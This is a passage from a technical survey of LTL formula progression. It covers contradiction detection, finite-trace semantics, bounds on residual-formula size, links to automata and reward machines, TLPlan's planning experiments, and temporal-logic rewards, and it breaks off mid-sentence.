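The other problem is that progression does no theorem proving. The standard example is F φ where φ can never be true, such as F(p ∧ ¬p). Under any label, p ∧ ¬p progresses to false, so the whole formula progresses to false ∨ F(p ∧ ¬p), which simplifies to F(p ∧ ¬p). The formula is false on every trace, but progression returns it unchanged at every label. G(p ∧ ¬p), by contrast, becomes false at the first label because G requires its operand to hold immediately.

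Contradictory formulas can arise by accident when people combine instructions. Suppose one person asks the robot to visit green and another asks it never to do so, giving F g ∧ G ¬g. On a white square, the rules return this formula unchanged. It becomes true ∧ false, which simplifies to false, only when the robot steps on green. If the robot stays off green, progression never reaches false, even though the task was impossible from the start.

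Bacchus and Kabanza accepted this weakness for the sake of speed. If testing the propositions is fast and the formula contains no "every" or "some" over objects, one progression step takes time proportional to the length of the formula, whereas deciding whether a formula is true on every trace is PSPACE-complete. A missed contradiction only makes their planner search longer, because it continues to extend a plan that it could have dropped. They cared about whether progression discarded enough bad plans to make the search manageable. In reinforcement learning, a missed contradiction means that the agent spends the rest of its episode on a task it cannot complete, without receiving the penalty that would signal failure.

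### What a complete check requires

To close the second gap, it is enough to recognise which formulas are true on every trace (tautologies) and which are false on every trace (absurdities). Let φ′ be the residual formula after progressing φ through a finite trace t. By the correctness theorem for progression, t is a good prefix of φ exactly when φ′ is a tautology, and a bad prefix exactly when φ′ is an absurdity.

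Amjad and colleagues proved this equivalence in Isabelle/HOL in their August 2026 paper. An earlier version appeared in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024). Bauer and Falcone had stated without proof in 2012 that progression to the constants true and false gives exactly the three-valued reading. The equivalence makes their statement precise. The statement is correct only if simplification turns every tautology into true and every absurdity into false, as (X a) ∨ (X ¬a) shows. Simplification therefore affects which verdicts a program can give, as well as how long its formulas become. With weaker simplification, any true or false that progression returns is still correct, but it may return them late or never.

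Amjad and colleagues describe a simple way to perform the full check. The program translates both the residual formula φ′ and its negation into Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it can read the trace while visiting an accepting state infinitely often. The program then searches each automaton for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting state. If the automaton for φ′ has no such cycle, then no trace satisfies φ′ and the verdict is false. If the automaton for ¬φ′ has none, the verdict is true. This method is slow because the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and the check has to run again whenever the residual formula changes.

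Most programs therefore use only simplification that takes less computation. This is reasonable for a task like T, where every possible label leads to true, false, T or something equivalent to F g. The full check makes more sense when formulas come from several people or an automatic generator, because contradictions are then more likely. Running it once on the original formula, before the agent starts, catches tasks that are impossible from the outset, such as F g ∧ G ¬g.

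### Traces that end

So far we have assumed that traces are infinite, but a robot's episode ends. Another approach is to build this into the logic. LTLf uses the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them on complete finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies it in detail. F φ requires φ to hold at some step before the trace ends, and G φ requires it to hold at every step up to the end. X φ requires a next step, so it is false at the last step, where a weaker version of "next" is true.

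Every LTLf formula is therefore either true or false once the trace is over. A program can find out which by progressing the formula through all the labels and then evaluating the residual formula on the empty trace. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) calls the result the formula's end value. Propositions and formulas whose main operator is F, U or X have end value false, since they require something that can no longer happen. Formulas whose main operator is G have end value true, since no step remains that could violate them. If the robot stops after reaching red, F g remains, so the task has failed. The task has succeeded if only G ¬b remains when the robot stops.

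The rule for X needs a correction here. On a trace with a single label, X G ¬b is false because there is no next step, but the ordinary rule progresses this formula to G ¬b, whose end value is true. The corrected rule gives G ¬b ∧ F true instead. F true requires at least one more label, so its end value is false.

Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, handle the end differently, by adding a special proposition to the last label. Their monitor progresses the formula twice at every step, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it continued. The first result shows whether the trace satisfies the formula so far. The monitor then checks whether any continuation could change that answer. For F p ∧ G ¬q, the results are:

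| Labels so far | Value if the trace ends now | Residual formula if it continues | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | false | F p ∧ G ¬q | violated for now |
| ∅, {p} | true | G ¬q | satisfied for now |
| ∅, {p}, {q} | false | false | violated for good |

A fourth verdict, "satisfied for good", applies to formulas such as F p once p has happened. Every LTLf formula has exactly one of the four verdicts after every label, whereas G F r never gets a verdict in LTL.

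Deciding whether a verdict holds only for now or for good requires the same kind of check as before, and for LTLf it is also PSPACE-complete. Winkler and colleagues nevertheless found it practical. They compared their progression monitor with one that first builds an automaton covering every possible trace. On formulas without arithmetic, the progression monitor handled 18% more of the test cases, because the automaton method ran out of time on large formulas. When both finished, the automaton method was about twice as fast.

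Some formulas also compare numbers, for instance by requiring that x increase at every step and equal 2 at some point. If x starts at 0 and then jumps to 3, no continuation can satisfy the formula, but detecting this requires reasoning about numbers as well as time. No algorithm can always determine the verdict for such formulas, although the check terminates for some useful classes of them.

LTLf makes it possible to judge tasks with permanent prohibitions, but it also changes what some formulas mean. In LTL, G F r and F G r mean very different things. In LTLf, both are true on a non-empty trace exactly when the last label contains r. For G F r, this is because an r in the last label makes F r true at every step, and without it F r fails at the last step. The two formulas differ in LTLf only on the empty trace, where G F r is true and F G r is false.

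Amjad and colleagues object to using finite-trace verdicts for processes that continue after the observation stops. Their example is a light that flashes on and off forever and a formula requiring it to be on infinitely often. The provisional verdict is "satisfied" if the observer stops while the light is on, and "violated" if the observer stops one step later, when it is off. LTLf suits tasks with a real end, but the verdict can still depend on who decides when the task ends. For example, a robot with the task G ¬b that can end its own episode succeeds by stopping after its first label, as long as it did not start on blue.

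## How large can the remaining formula grow, and how does progression relate to automata?

Simplification determines how soon progression reaches a verdict and affects how much time and memory it needs. A single step takes time proportional to the length of the current formula if the program stores a pointer wherever the rules copy a whole formula. But the current formula can become much longer than the original task, and a single task can lead to a huge number of different residual formulas. Length and number need separate treatment because a task may have many residual formulas that are all short.

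### Growth during an episode

The formula G F p, which requires p infinitely often, progresses to F p ∧ G F p when the label lacks p. A second label without p gives F p ∧ (F p ∧ G F p), and each further one adds another F p. After 1,000 such steps, the formula contains 1,000 extra copies of F p, and the program has processed about half a million copies in total. When p occurs, all the copies become true and only G F p remains.

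Deeper nesting makes the formula grow faster. The task of patrolling forever between red and green can be written G F (r ∧ F g). Each step on red without green adds a new copy of F(r ∧ F g) and lengthens every existing copy by one F g. A robot that waits on red for 100 steps therefore accumulates 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 extra copies of F g. For a fixed task, this growth is polynomial in the number of steps, and each further level of nested F, G or U can raise the degree by one.

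The growth comes from reading the labels in order. Roşu and Havelund (2005), in *Rewriting-Based Techniques for Runtime Verification*, also describe an efficient algorithm that reads them backwards from the last label, but consider it unusable in most practical situations. A learning agent couldn't use it either, because the agent has to choose actions before the trace is complete.

### Merging duplicates

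Replacing φ ∧ φ with φ doesn't remove the repeated F p in F p ∧ (F p ∧ G F p), because the two sides of the outer "and" are different formulas. A program also has to ignore brackets and order, which it can do most simply by storing the formulas joined by "and" as a set.

In one such normal form, a formula is a set of sets. Each inner set lists requirements that must all hold, and the outer set lists the alternatives. A formula such as F p counts as a single item, whatever is inside it. F p ∧ G F p becomes {{F p, G F p}}, and adding another F p changes nothing, since a set contains each item only once. The robot's task T, which is ¬b U (r ∧ F g), becomes {{F g}, {T}} on red, and further steps on red don't change it.

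Roy and Huang use a normal form of this kind, with sets of clauses over the subformulas of the original formula. Only finitely many such sets exist, so their search through residual formulas must terminate.

Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE*, use "exclusive or" (⊕, true when exactly one side is) in place of "or". They rewrite φ ∨ ψ as φ ⊕ ψ ⊕ (φ ∧ ψ) and ¬φ as true ⊕ φ, then cancel duplicates. Any two formulas that propositional logic proves equivalent end up in the same form. This allowed them to bound the length of a residual formula:

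- If the original formula has length m, it has at most m subformulas that can appear as items, so at most 2ᵐ different conjunctions of items exist.
- Each conjunction lists at most m items, and a pointer to one of m items takes about log m bits.
- The whole formula therefore takes on the order of m · 2ᵐ · log m bits.

Their theorem has one more factor of m because EAGLE, their monitoring system, also handles operators about the past, which store formulas of their own. The bound is exponential in m but does not depend on the length of the trace, so a monitor can run indefinitely with bounded memory. Keeping formulas in this form takes far longer in the worst case than the progression step itself, and their bound on the time per step is of order m⁴ · 2²ᵐ · log² m.

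Normal forms can also make a formula longer. Suppose a robot has ten errands of the form F(rᵢ ∧ F gᵢ) and has reached r₁ to r₁₀, but none of the gᵢ. Its residual formula is a conjunction of ten brackets of the form F gᵢ ∨ F(rᵢ ∧ F gᵢ). Writing this as a set of alternatives means choosing one side of every bracket, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inner sets of ten items each. A program that uses the fact that F(rᵢ ∧ F gᵢ) implies F gᵢ needs only one inner set, but this implication doesn't follow from propositional logic alone.

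Amjad and colleagues cite two groups, one working on software testing and the other on monitoring distributed systems, who found that simplifying the formula after every step kept it manageable in most practical cases. They also cite Roşu and Havelund's warning that the formula can still grow exponentially in pathological cases. A counting argument shows why no simplifier can eliminate these cases.

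### Counting the residual formulas

The task of visiting n places in any order can be written as F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ. Visiting pᵢ removes F pᵢ, so the residual formula lists the places still to visit. Every subset of the n places can occur, which gives 2ⁿ residual formulas, or 1,024 for n = 10. No two are equivalent, because if only one of them contains F pᵢ, a trace that visits every place except pᵢ satisfies the other but not that one. Yet none of the 1,024 formulas is longer than the original, and a single episode produces at most 11 of them, because places are removed from the formula but never added back.

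The progression rules only copy subformulas of the original formula and combine them with "and", "or" and "not", which gives an upper bound for every task. If m subformulas can appear, the truth table for such a combination has 2ᵐ rows, one for each way of making the m subformulas true or false. Each row's result is true or false, so there are 2^(2ᵐ) different tables. Combinations with the same table are equivalent, so a program that merges them has at most 2^(2ᵐ) residual formulas. For the ten places, this doubly exponential bound is 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits, although the true count is 1,024.

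Some tasks do come close to the bound. Imagine a monitor that reads a list of n-bit words and then a query word, and has to decide whether the query was on the list. The proposition s marks the start of a listed word and q marks the start of the query. The next n labels give the bits, with a present for 1 and absent for 0. Writing Xⁱ for i copies of X, the task is

F(s ∧ ⋀ᵢ₌₁ⁿ ((Xⁱ a ∧ F(q ∧ Xⁱ a)) ∨ (Xⁱ ¬a ∧ F(q ∧ Xⁱ ¬a))))

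The formula requires some listed word to agree with the query at every position i from 1 to n. Before the query arrives, lists with different sets of words must leave residual formulas that aren't equivalent, because if a word w is on only one of two lists, the query w satisfies the task only after that list. There are 2ⁿ words, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of listed words, each with its own residual formula. For n = 5, the task has fewer than 150 symbols, not counting brackets, but more than four billion residual formulas. The task is also co-safe, so restricting an agent to tasks with a definite finish does not prevent this growth.

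The same argument shows that some residual formulas must be long, whatever notation or simplifier is used. With k bits, a program can distinguish at most 2ᵏ formulas, so distinguishing 2^(2ⁿ) of them takes at least 2ⁿ bits in the worst case, one for each word that may or may not be on the list.

The task's length m grows roughly with n², because reaching position i takes i copies of X, so the number of residual formulas is about 2^(2^(c√m)) for some constant c. Kupferman and Vardi proved a lower bound of this kind in 2005 for deterministic automata, which have exactly one next state for each state and label. Kupferman and Rosenberg replaced √m with m in *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata* (2010), so the lower bound now matches the upper bound up to the constant in the exponent. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) wrote out the formulas from that work, with corrections, when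 they added them to the Spot library. One family of these formulas attaches a position code to every letter of a word, so the formula can compare letters with the same code instead of counting along the whole word with X.

### Why some papers say "exponential"

Papers describe the worst case as exponential or doubly exponential, often because they measure different things. An automaton is nondeterministic if it can have several next states for the same label, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices succeeds. A nondeterministic automaton for the word-list task can guess which listed word will match and store only that one, which takes exponentially many states. A deterministic automaton must store the whole list because the query comes later, and this takes doubly exponentially many states. Progression is deterministic, so the number of residual formulas is also doubly exponential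 in the worst case.

| Quantity | Worst case for a formula of length m | F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F p₁₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one residual formula | exponential | no longer than the original |
| Number of inequivalent residual formulas | doubly exponential | 1,024 |
| States of a deterministic automaton | doubly exponential | 1,024 |
| States of a nondeterministic Büchi automaton | exponential | 1,024 |

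The last entry in the right-hand column comes from *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, which shows that even a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ needs 2ⁿ states.

Work on monitoring usually reports the memory needed to store one residual formula. Barringer and colleagues compare their exponential bound with a lower bound of 2^√m, which they attribute to *Generating Optimal Linear Temporal Logic Monitors by Coinduction* by Sen, Roşu and Agha. Exponential memory is consistent with the doubly exponential count of residual formulas, since storing one of N possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Thati and Roşu (2005) give exponential bounds for a logic with time limits, where m includes the sum of all the numbers in the formula. A deadline of 100 steps adds 100 to m, although it takes only three digits to write.

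### The residual formulas as an automaton

Once a program merges enough duplicates to leave finitely many residual formulas, those formulas can serve as the states of a deterministic automaton. To build it, start from the original formula, progress it through every possible label, and repeat this with each new formula until nothing new appears. For the robot's task T, the result has four states:

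| Current state | To T | To F g | To true | To false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | neither r nor b | r without g | r and g | b without r |
| F g | never | no g | g | never |
| true | never | never | every label | never |
| false | never | never | never | every label |

The automaton starts in T and accepts when it reaches true.

The number of states the program finds depends on how well it simplifies formulas. If it only removes constants, it never finishes, because every further visit to red lengthens the formula. If it merges propositionally equivalent formulas, it finds five states, because it still treats F g ∨ T and F g as different. If it also merges these two, which are equivalent, it finds the four states in the table. No deterministic automaton for T can have fewer, since each of the four formulas is satisfied by a different set of continuations.

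Having all the states also helps detect failures that progression alone misses, such as the contradictory formula F(p ∧ ¬p). In the automaton, this formula is a state that leads only to itself, so it can't reach true. If a formula that passes the syntactic test for co-safety can't reach true, no trace satisfies it, because progression turns such a formula into true on every trace that satisfies it.

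The states produced by progression are not enough for tasks that never end. All the residual formulas of G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₙ are equivalent to the original, so merging equivalent formulas leaves a single state, which cannot distinguish success from failure. *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* shows that the smallest Büchi automaton for this task has n + 1 states. Such an automaton can wait for p₁, then p₂, and so on through pₙ, signal that the round is complete, and start again. It must track its place in the round, which is not part of the residual formula.

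### Derivatives and the "after" function

The same construction already existed for regular expressions, which describe patterns in strings. In 1964, Janusz Brzozowski defined the derivative of an expression with respect to a letter as an expression for whatever may follow that letter at the start of a matching string. For example, (rg)* describes any number of repetitions of "rg". Its derivative with respect to r is g(rg)*, because after an r the string must continue with g and may then repeat the pattern. Its derivative with respect to g matches nothing, since no matching string begins with g.

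The rules for derivatives closely resemble those for progression. The derivative of "R or S" combines the derivatives of R and S with "or", just as progression works on both sides of "or". The derivative of R* contains another copy of R*, just as progressing G φ leaves another G φ. There are also finitely many Brzozowski derivatives only after one merges duplicates, and the merged derivatives are the states of a deterministic automaton.

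Roşu and Viswanathan later applied the idea to monitoring, with algorithms that rewrite an expression into a new one after each event. They used extended regular expressions, which allow "not", and proved that monitoring these takes exponential space in the worst case. Merging duplicates well therefore can't always prevent exponential growth for these expressions, and the same is true for LTL.

Modern translations from LTL to automata use progression in the same way. The "after" function of Esparza and Křetínský produces formulas that form part of the automaton's states. In older translations, as Abate and colleagues explain, the algorithm only numbered the states of a deterministic automaton. In newer ones, each state includes formulas that describe what remains to be done. For tasks that never end, the automata that Abate and colleagues use store a second formula, which tracks progress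 within the current round.

### Building everything or only what occurs

A program can construct the whole automaton before the agent acts, or it can compute each residual formula when the agent first needs it. In the ten-place task, the automaton has 1,024 states and the ten propositions allow 1,024 labels, so a complete transition table has 1,048,576 entries. If no two places overlap, only 11 labels can occur and the table shrinks to 11,264 entries. An agent that instead progresses its formula at each step of a 100-step episode performs 100 progressions and encounters at most 11 formulas.

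Roşu and Havelund implemented both approaches for monitoring. One program progresses formulas during the run and caches the results, so it can look up any formula and label pair it has seen before. The cache gradually becomes part of the automaton. The other program builds the smallest possible machine in advance, which then reads traces without rewriting formulas.

Roy and Huang use the on-demand approach to find a trace on which two formulas disagree. Their program progresses both formulas together and stops when one would accept the trace so far and the other would reject it. To compare a U b with F b, it tries the label ∅, which turns a U b into false and leaves F b unchanged. Adding {b} then turns F b into true, so the trace ∅, {b} separates them. In the worst case the search visits doubly exponentially many pairs, so they limited it to 100,000 pairs. This limit never changed the final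 result in their experiments, which is encouraging for everyday specifications. However, their target formulas had at most seven operators and propositions, far too few for the word-list task at any interesting size.

Computing formulas on demand does not reduce the worst case. A trace that lists many words still produces a long residual formula, and an agent that trains for long enough may encounter most of the residual formulas. On-demand construction helps most when tasks are numerous or their automata are large, and each episode uses only a small part of them. Abate and colleagues use it for this reason. For F r ∧ F G y, their program begins with only the initial state and adds the next one when the robot enters a red zone. An earlier method for the same setting had to build each automaton in full and then enumerate its accepting paths, which restricted the method to relatively simple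 tasks.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs rewards. For each state u and label σ, it specifies the next state δ(u, σ) and the reward ρ(u, σ). The automaton for T becomes a reward machine if the move into true earns 1, the move into false earns −1, and every other move earns 0.

Reward machines can also express rewards that do not come from progressing a single formula to true. A designer can add a reward of 0.1 for the move from T to F g, to reward the agent for reaching red. A machine can give a reward of 1 whenever a robot delivers coffee and then return to its starting state, so that every delivery is rewarded. A machine with two states can reward every second visit to green. LTL cannot express that condition, because no LTL formula can distinguish an odd number of earlier visits from an even number.

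A fixed automaton or reward machine is the better choice when the agent has one task, known in advance, and the machine is reasonably small. The designer builds the machine once, and every later step is a table lookup. Before training begins, a program can merge equivalent states and find those from which success is impossible. The agent can also learn a separate policy for each state, which Abate and colleagues describe as the common approach for a single task. If the task changes from one episode to the next, those policies are no longer useful because the new automaton has different states. Progression then has an advantage because it can start immediately on any formula.

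## Where did progression come from, and how did it reach problems with rewards?

Progression began as a way to speed up planning programs. A planner receives an initial state, a goal and a list of actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so blind search fails on all but small problems. Bacchus and Kabanza wanted to let people specify which sequences weren't worth trying. They presented the idea at a European planning workshop in 1995 and published the full account as a journal article in 2000.

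In between, their 1996 conference paper *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* used the same technique for a different purpose, making the formula itself the goal. For example, a robot might have to keep a door open throughout its work. LTL describes infinite traces but a plan is finite, so they assumed that the plan's last state repeats forever when checking whether it satisfies the formula. Under this assumption, a plan that never reaches green violates F g, and a plan that never touches blue satisfies G ¬b.

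### How TLPlan searches

TLPlan, the planner described in the 2000 article, starts in the initial state and works forwards. It attaches a formula to every state it reaches, beginning with a rule that the user has written for the domain. At each state it does the following:

1. If the state satisfies the goal, it returns the actions taken so far as its plan.
2. Otherwise, it progresses the state's formula through the state.
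3. If the result is false, it abandons the state.
4. If not, it tries the available actions and attaches the progressed formula to each state they lead to.

When the planner abandons a state, it also skips everything that could have followed. With ten actions available at each step, that rules out up to 10²⁰ continuations of 20 steps.

TLPlan tests for the goal before it progresses the formula, so it never progresses the formula through the last state of its plan. This is harmless when the formula only guides the search. But if the formula were a task such as G ¬b, TLPlan could accept a plan whose last move takes the robot onto a blue square.

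Earlier planners also accepted advice, but users often had to write it in terms of the planner's inner workings. For example, one PRODIGY rule specifies which variable bindings to select when the current goal is to clear a block and a particular operator is being considered. To write such a rule, the user has to understand the search algorithm. A TLPlan rule mentions only things in the domain, such as blocks or trucks, and can also depend on earlier states through the progressed formula.

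### A rule for stacking blocks

In the blocks world, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, holding one at a time. One of the article's simpler rules forbids picking up a block from the table unless the goal places that block on another one:

G (for every clear block x: if x is on the table and the goal does not place x on another block, then X ¬holding(x))

Suppose blocks A and B are both on the table with nothing on top of them, and the goal is to have B on A. Progressing the rule through this state means checking both blocks. The goal doesn't place A on anything, so A contributes the requirement ¬holding(A) for the next step. B has to go on A, so it contributes nothing. The result is

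¬holding(A) ∧ the original rule

The hand can now pick up either block. If it picks up A, the new state contains holding(A), the formula progresses to false and TLPlan abandons the branch. If it picks up B, this meets the requirement and the search continues. Stacking B on A then reaches the goal. The rule narrows the search but doesn't fully determine the plan, since it would also allow the hand to put B straight back on the table, which achieves nothing.

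For their experiments, Bacchus and Kabanza wrote a stronger strategy based on "good towers", which are towers that don't have to be taken apart to reach the goal. It has three parts:

- Never take apart a good tower, and add a block to one only if the result is still a good tower.
- Never put a block on a bad tower, because the hand will have to remove it again.
- Never pick up a block from the table before the tower it belongs on is ready.

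Each part restricts only the next state, so the extra requirements expire after one step and the formula doesn't keep growing during the search. With this strategy, TLPlan solves blocks-world problems without backtracking, and its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest.

### The experiments

Bacchus and Kabanza tested TLPlan in six domains. Its main rivals were IPP and Blackbox, which had performed best at the 1998 planning competition. Three of the domains give the clearest numbers:

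| Domain | TLPlan | Other planners |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, random rearrangements | 100 blocks in about 8 minutes | reached their limit at about 11 or 12 blocks |
| Briefcase world, 37 problems about carrying objects between places | under 0.2 seconds each | IPP was slower on every problem and failed to solve five |
| Logistics, 30 problems about deliveries by truck and plane | 0.2 to 14.5 seconds | Blackbox took 0.6 to 1,609 seconds |

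In one briefcase problem, collecting six objects from six places, TLPlan took 0.047 seconds and IPP took 3,094. TLPlan's logistics plans were also at least as short as Blackbox's on all 30 problems, although TLPlan returned the first plan it found without optimizing for length. The other planners ran on faster machines, so hardware doesn't explain the differences in speed.

The other domains involved changing tyres, scheduling machines in a workshop, and stacking blocks on a table with room for only three towers. In the block-stacking domain, a short, partial strategy worked well on small problems. It protected good towers and moved a block to its final position whenever possible. It didn't include a way to create opportunities for such moves, so it became less useful as the problems grew. A longer strategy that also uncovered the blocks needed next solved larger problems without backtracking.

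Control rules also sped up TLPlan's search for the shortest possible plans, in which it tried all shorter sequences first. With the good-tower strategy, it found the shortest plans for 18 blocks in 42 seconds on average, while seven blocks took more than 1,000 seconds without the strategy.

In these comparisons, TLPlan had information that IPP and Blackbox did not, so the results mostly measure the value of good advice. The comparison with PRODIGY is more even, because PRODIGY had 11 control rules for the blocks world. PRODIGY still failed on six of the ten problems with nine blocks and on every larger one. So advice is enough only if it rules out unhelpful sequences and the planner can apply it with little computation. In 2002, TLPlan won the hand-tailored track of the International Planning Competition, where teams could write domain knowledge for their planners.

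### Who writes the rules?

The obvious objection is that a person has to write the control rules. The logistics strategy, with its auxiliary definitions, fills about three pages of the article. A badly written rule can also exclude every plan that reaches the goal, and TLPlan users have to avoid this themselves.

Bacchus and Kabanza replied that writing rules was manageable in practice. Undergraduates at the University of Waterloo, most of them in their first AI course, had successfully written rules for many domains. One student's car-pool planner produced plans of 50 steps in about 60 seconds, and its rules removed over 80% of the states the search generated. Ideas also carried over between domains. For example, "don't drive to a place where there is nothing to do" works for briefcases, delivery trucks and car pools. Users could add one rule at a time and stop when the planner was fast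 enough. Bacchus and Kabanza acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal and that only a wider group of users could settle the question. They hoped that programs would eventually derive the rules automatically.

### Did the planner need progression?

Another question is whether TLPlan's speed came from progression or just from the rules. Doherty and Kvarnström, in *TALplanner* (1999), built two versions of a similar planner. One progressed its control formulas. The other translated them once into statements with explicit time points, such as "at every time t up to the end of the plan so far", and checked these against each partial plan. All three planners used the good-tower strategy:

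| Blocks | TLPlan | TALplanner with progression | TALplanner without progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| 280 | 4,298 s | 394 s | 474 s |
| 460 | 32,303 s | 3,208 s | 1,900 s |
| 820 | too large for memory | 10,487 s | 12,838 s |

Neither version of TALplanner was consistently faster. Progression lets a planner do some of the checking once for all the successors of a state, but the planner has to store a formula for every state waiting to be explored. On a problem with 820 blocks, the version with progression used about 96 megabytes and the version without it about 19. Doherty and Kvarnström attributed TALplanner's lead over TLPlan mainly to better-optimised code. The results suggest that in the blocks world, the advice mattered much more than how the planner evaluated it.

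They also extended progression to actions that take several time steps. Bacchus and Kabanza's earlier method gave actions a duration but did not represent the states between the start and the end. If a robot's move starts and ends on white but crosses blue halfway, checking only the two ends would miss the violation of G ¬b. TALplanner progresses the formula through every time point during the action.

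A more radical alternative removes the formula before planning begins. Rintanen, in *Incorporation of Temporal Logic Control into Plan Operators* (2000), rewrote the actions so that they could no longer violate the control rules. In the example with blocks A and B, the rule amounts to

G ((clear(A) ∧ ontable(A)) → X ¬holding(A))

Picking up A from the table violates this rule whenever A is clear and on the table. The hand can only pick it up under those conditions, so the translation makes the action impossible. For a rule with "until", the translation adds a new fact that records whether the obligation is active. Actions switch this fact on and off, and any action that would violate an active obligation becomes unavailable. Rintanen describes the encoding as an implicit way of doing progression, since the extra facts store what a residual formula would otherwise express.

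The translated actions grow only polynomially with the rules, but the method doesn't cover all of LTL. Each rule must be a disjunction of simple facts or their negations with a single X or U formula that has simple operands. Any planner that supports effects that depend on the current state can use the translated actions. On four logistics problems, TLPlan needed between 0.13 and 0.52 seconds with translated actions and between 0.33 and 1.94 seconds with progression. Without any advice, it found no plan within an hour.

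IPP, which searches backwards from the goal, also benefited, solving one problem in 15 seconds instead of 1,548. But when Rintanen wrote the rules with "until" instead of "next", IPP did not finish within two hours on any of the four problems, while TLPlan slowed down only slightly. Rintanen also points out that checking whether a control rule preserves at least one plan is PSPACE-hard, which makes it difficult to verify handwritten rules automatically.

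### Pruning does not point towards the goal

Progression is better at excluding bad actions than at finding good ones. In *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search* (2006), Baier and McIlraith made this criticism of planners that prune with the goal formula itself. A goal such as "the door must always be open" allows pruning, because any action that closes the door makes the formula false. But F g never progresses to false, so the planner prunes nothing and gets no guidance towards green.

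Baier and McIlraith instead translated each goal formula into a nondeterministic automaton and added its states to the planning problem as new facts. The goal then became reaching an accepting state of the automaton, so they could use FF, a planner that estimates how far each state is from the goal. For a goal such as F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, they built a separate small automaton for each part, because a single automaton would need 2ⁿ states.

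On 16 problems in which a robot moves between rooms, FF solved 13 and TLPlan solved 10. On one of them, FF took 0.03 seconds and TLPlan took 13.9. Extra handwritten advice reduced TLPlan's time to 0.15 seconds, but TLPlan still ran out of memory on the six problems it had failed to solve before. However, FF produced a longer plan for another problem, with 32 steps compared with TLPlan's 14.

The criticism applies most strongly when the formula is the whole task. The good-tower strategy guides the search well because its author already knew how to solve blocks-world problems and wrote that knowledge as rules about the next state. A task such as F g contains no such knowledge, so the guidance must come from elsewhere.

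### Rewards in a logic of the past

When actions have uncertain effects or several aims compete, a planner needs a measure of how much each outcome is worth, which control formulas don't provide. Bacchus began working on this with Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove while the TLPlan research was still under way. Their 1996 paper *Rewarding Behaviors* attached rewards to formulas about the past, and their 1997 paper *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* developed a second way to solve such problems.

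The past logic replaces "next" and "until" with operators that look backwards:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y φ | φ held one step ago |
| O φ | φ holds now or held at some earlier step |
| φ S ψ | ψ holds now or held at some earlier step, and φ has held at every step since then |

The agent receives the reward whenever the formula is true of the history so far. For example, p ∧ ¬Y O p gives a reward only the first time p happens, because it is true only when p holds now and held at no earlier step. For the robot on the coloured grid, g ∧ O(r ∧ ¬Y O b) rewards every visit to green after the robot has reached red without touching blue first. Whether such a formula is true depends only on the history, so the agent never has to wait to find out whether it has earned a reward.

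To turn the problem into an ordinary MDP, a program has to add enough memory to each state to evaluate the formula. The key is a law that mirrors the one for U:

φ S ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ))

Regression works like progression in the opposite direction. It applies a formula about the past to the current state and gives a formula about the history up to the previous step. For example, suppose the reward formula is q ∧ Y Y p, meaning "q now and p two steps ago". Regressing it through a state where q holds gives Y p, which the earlier history must satisfy. Regressing it through a state where q does not hold gives false.

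The 1996 method lists all the states of the new MDP and labels each with the truth values of the parts of the reward formula that matter there. In the 1997 method, Bacchus and colleagues avoid listing states. They describe the problem with yes-or-no variables and add new variables for the past. For q ∧ Y Y p, two are enough:

- t₁ stands for Y p, and its new value is the value p had one step earlier.
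- t₂ stands for Y Y p, and its new value is the value t₁ had one step earlier.

The reward then depends only on whether q and t₂ are true now. The method adds at most one variable per temporal operator in the formulas, so this step is fast. Each extra variable can double the number of states, but the method relies on solvers that represent policies as decision trees and can ignore variables that make no difference.

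Such a solver can even omit parts of the history that don't affect the best policy. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If bad weather makes every delivery attempt too risky, the best policy doesn't depend on when the order arrived, so the solver can leave that information out of the tree. In other problems, the policy needs a detailed record of the past, and the tree can become exponentially large.

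### Paying rewards by progression

Thiébaux and colleagues, including Kabanza, returned to formulas about the future in work first published in 2002 and presented in full in 2006. They wanted to use solvers that start from the initial state and explore only as much of the MDP as necessary. The 1996 method could require computationally heavy preprocessing of every state before such a solver could start. The 1997 method created too many states for a solver that handles them one by one. Progression suits these solvers because it computes the memory for a new state from the state before it.

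Their language, $FLTL, adds the symbol $ to LTL, meaning "the agent receives the reward now". The formula G(p → $) gives a reward every time p is true, and G(p → G $) gives one at every step from the first p onwards. The language uses a weak "until", written W here to distinguish it from U. The formula φ W ψ requires φ to hold until ψ does, but allows ψ never to happen. The first occurrence of p therefore earns a reward under

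¬p W (p ∧ $)

With the ordinary U, the formula would also require p to happen eventually. Giving or withholding rewards cannot make p happen, so Thiébaux and colleagues left such requirements out of the language.

The progression rule for W is the same as for U. The only new question is whether $ counts as true or false at a given step, and the program answers it by trying the cheaper option first:

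1. Progress the formula with $ replaced by false, which means paying nothing.
2. If the result is anything except false, pay nothing and keep the result.
3. If the result is false, pay the reward, and progress the original formula again with $ replaced by true.

The agent thus receives a reward only when withholding it would violate the formula. So G(p → $) gives no reward at steps where p is false, although rewarding the agent there would also be consistent with the formula.

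The robot's task can serve as an example. Let R be ¬g W (g ∧ $), which pays for the first visit to green. The reward for the whole task is then

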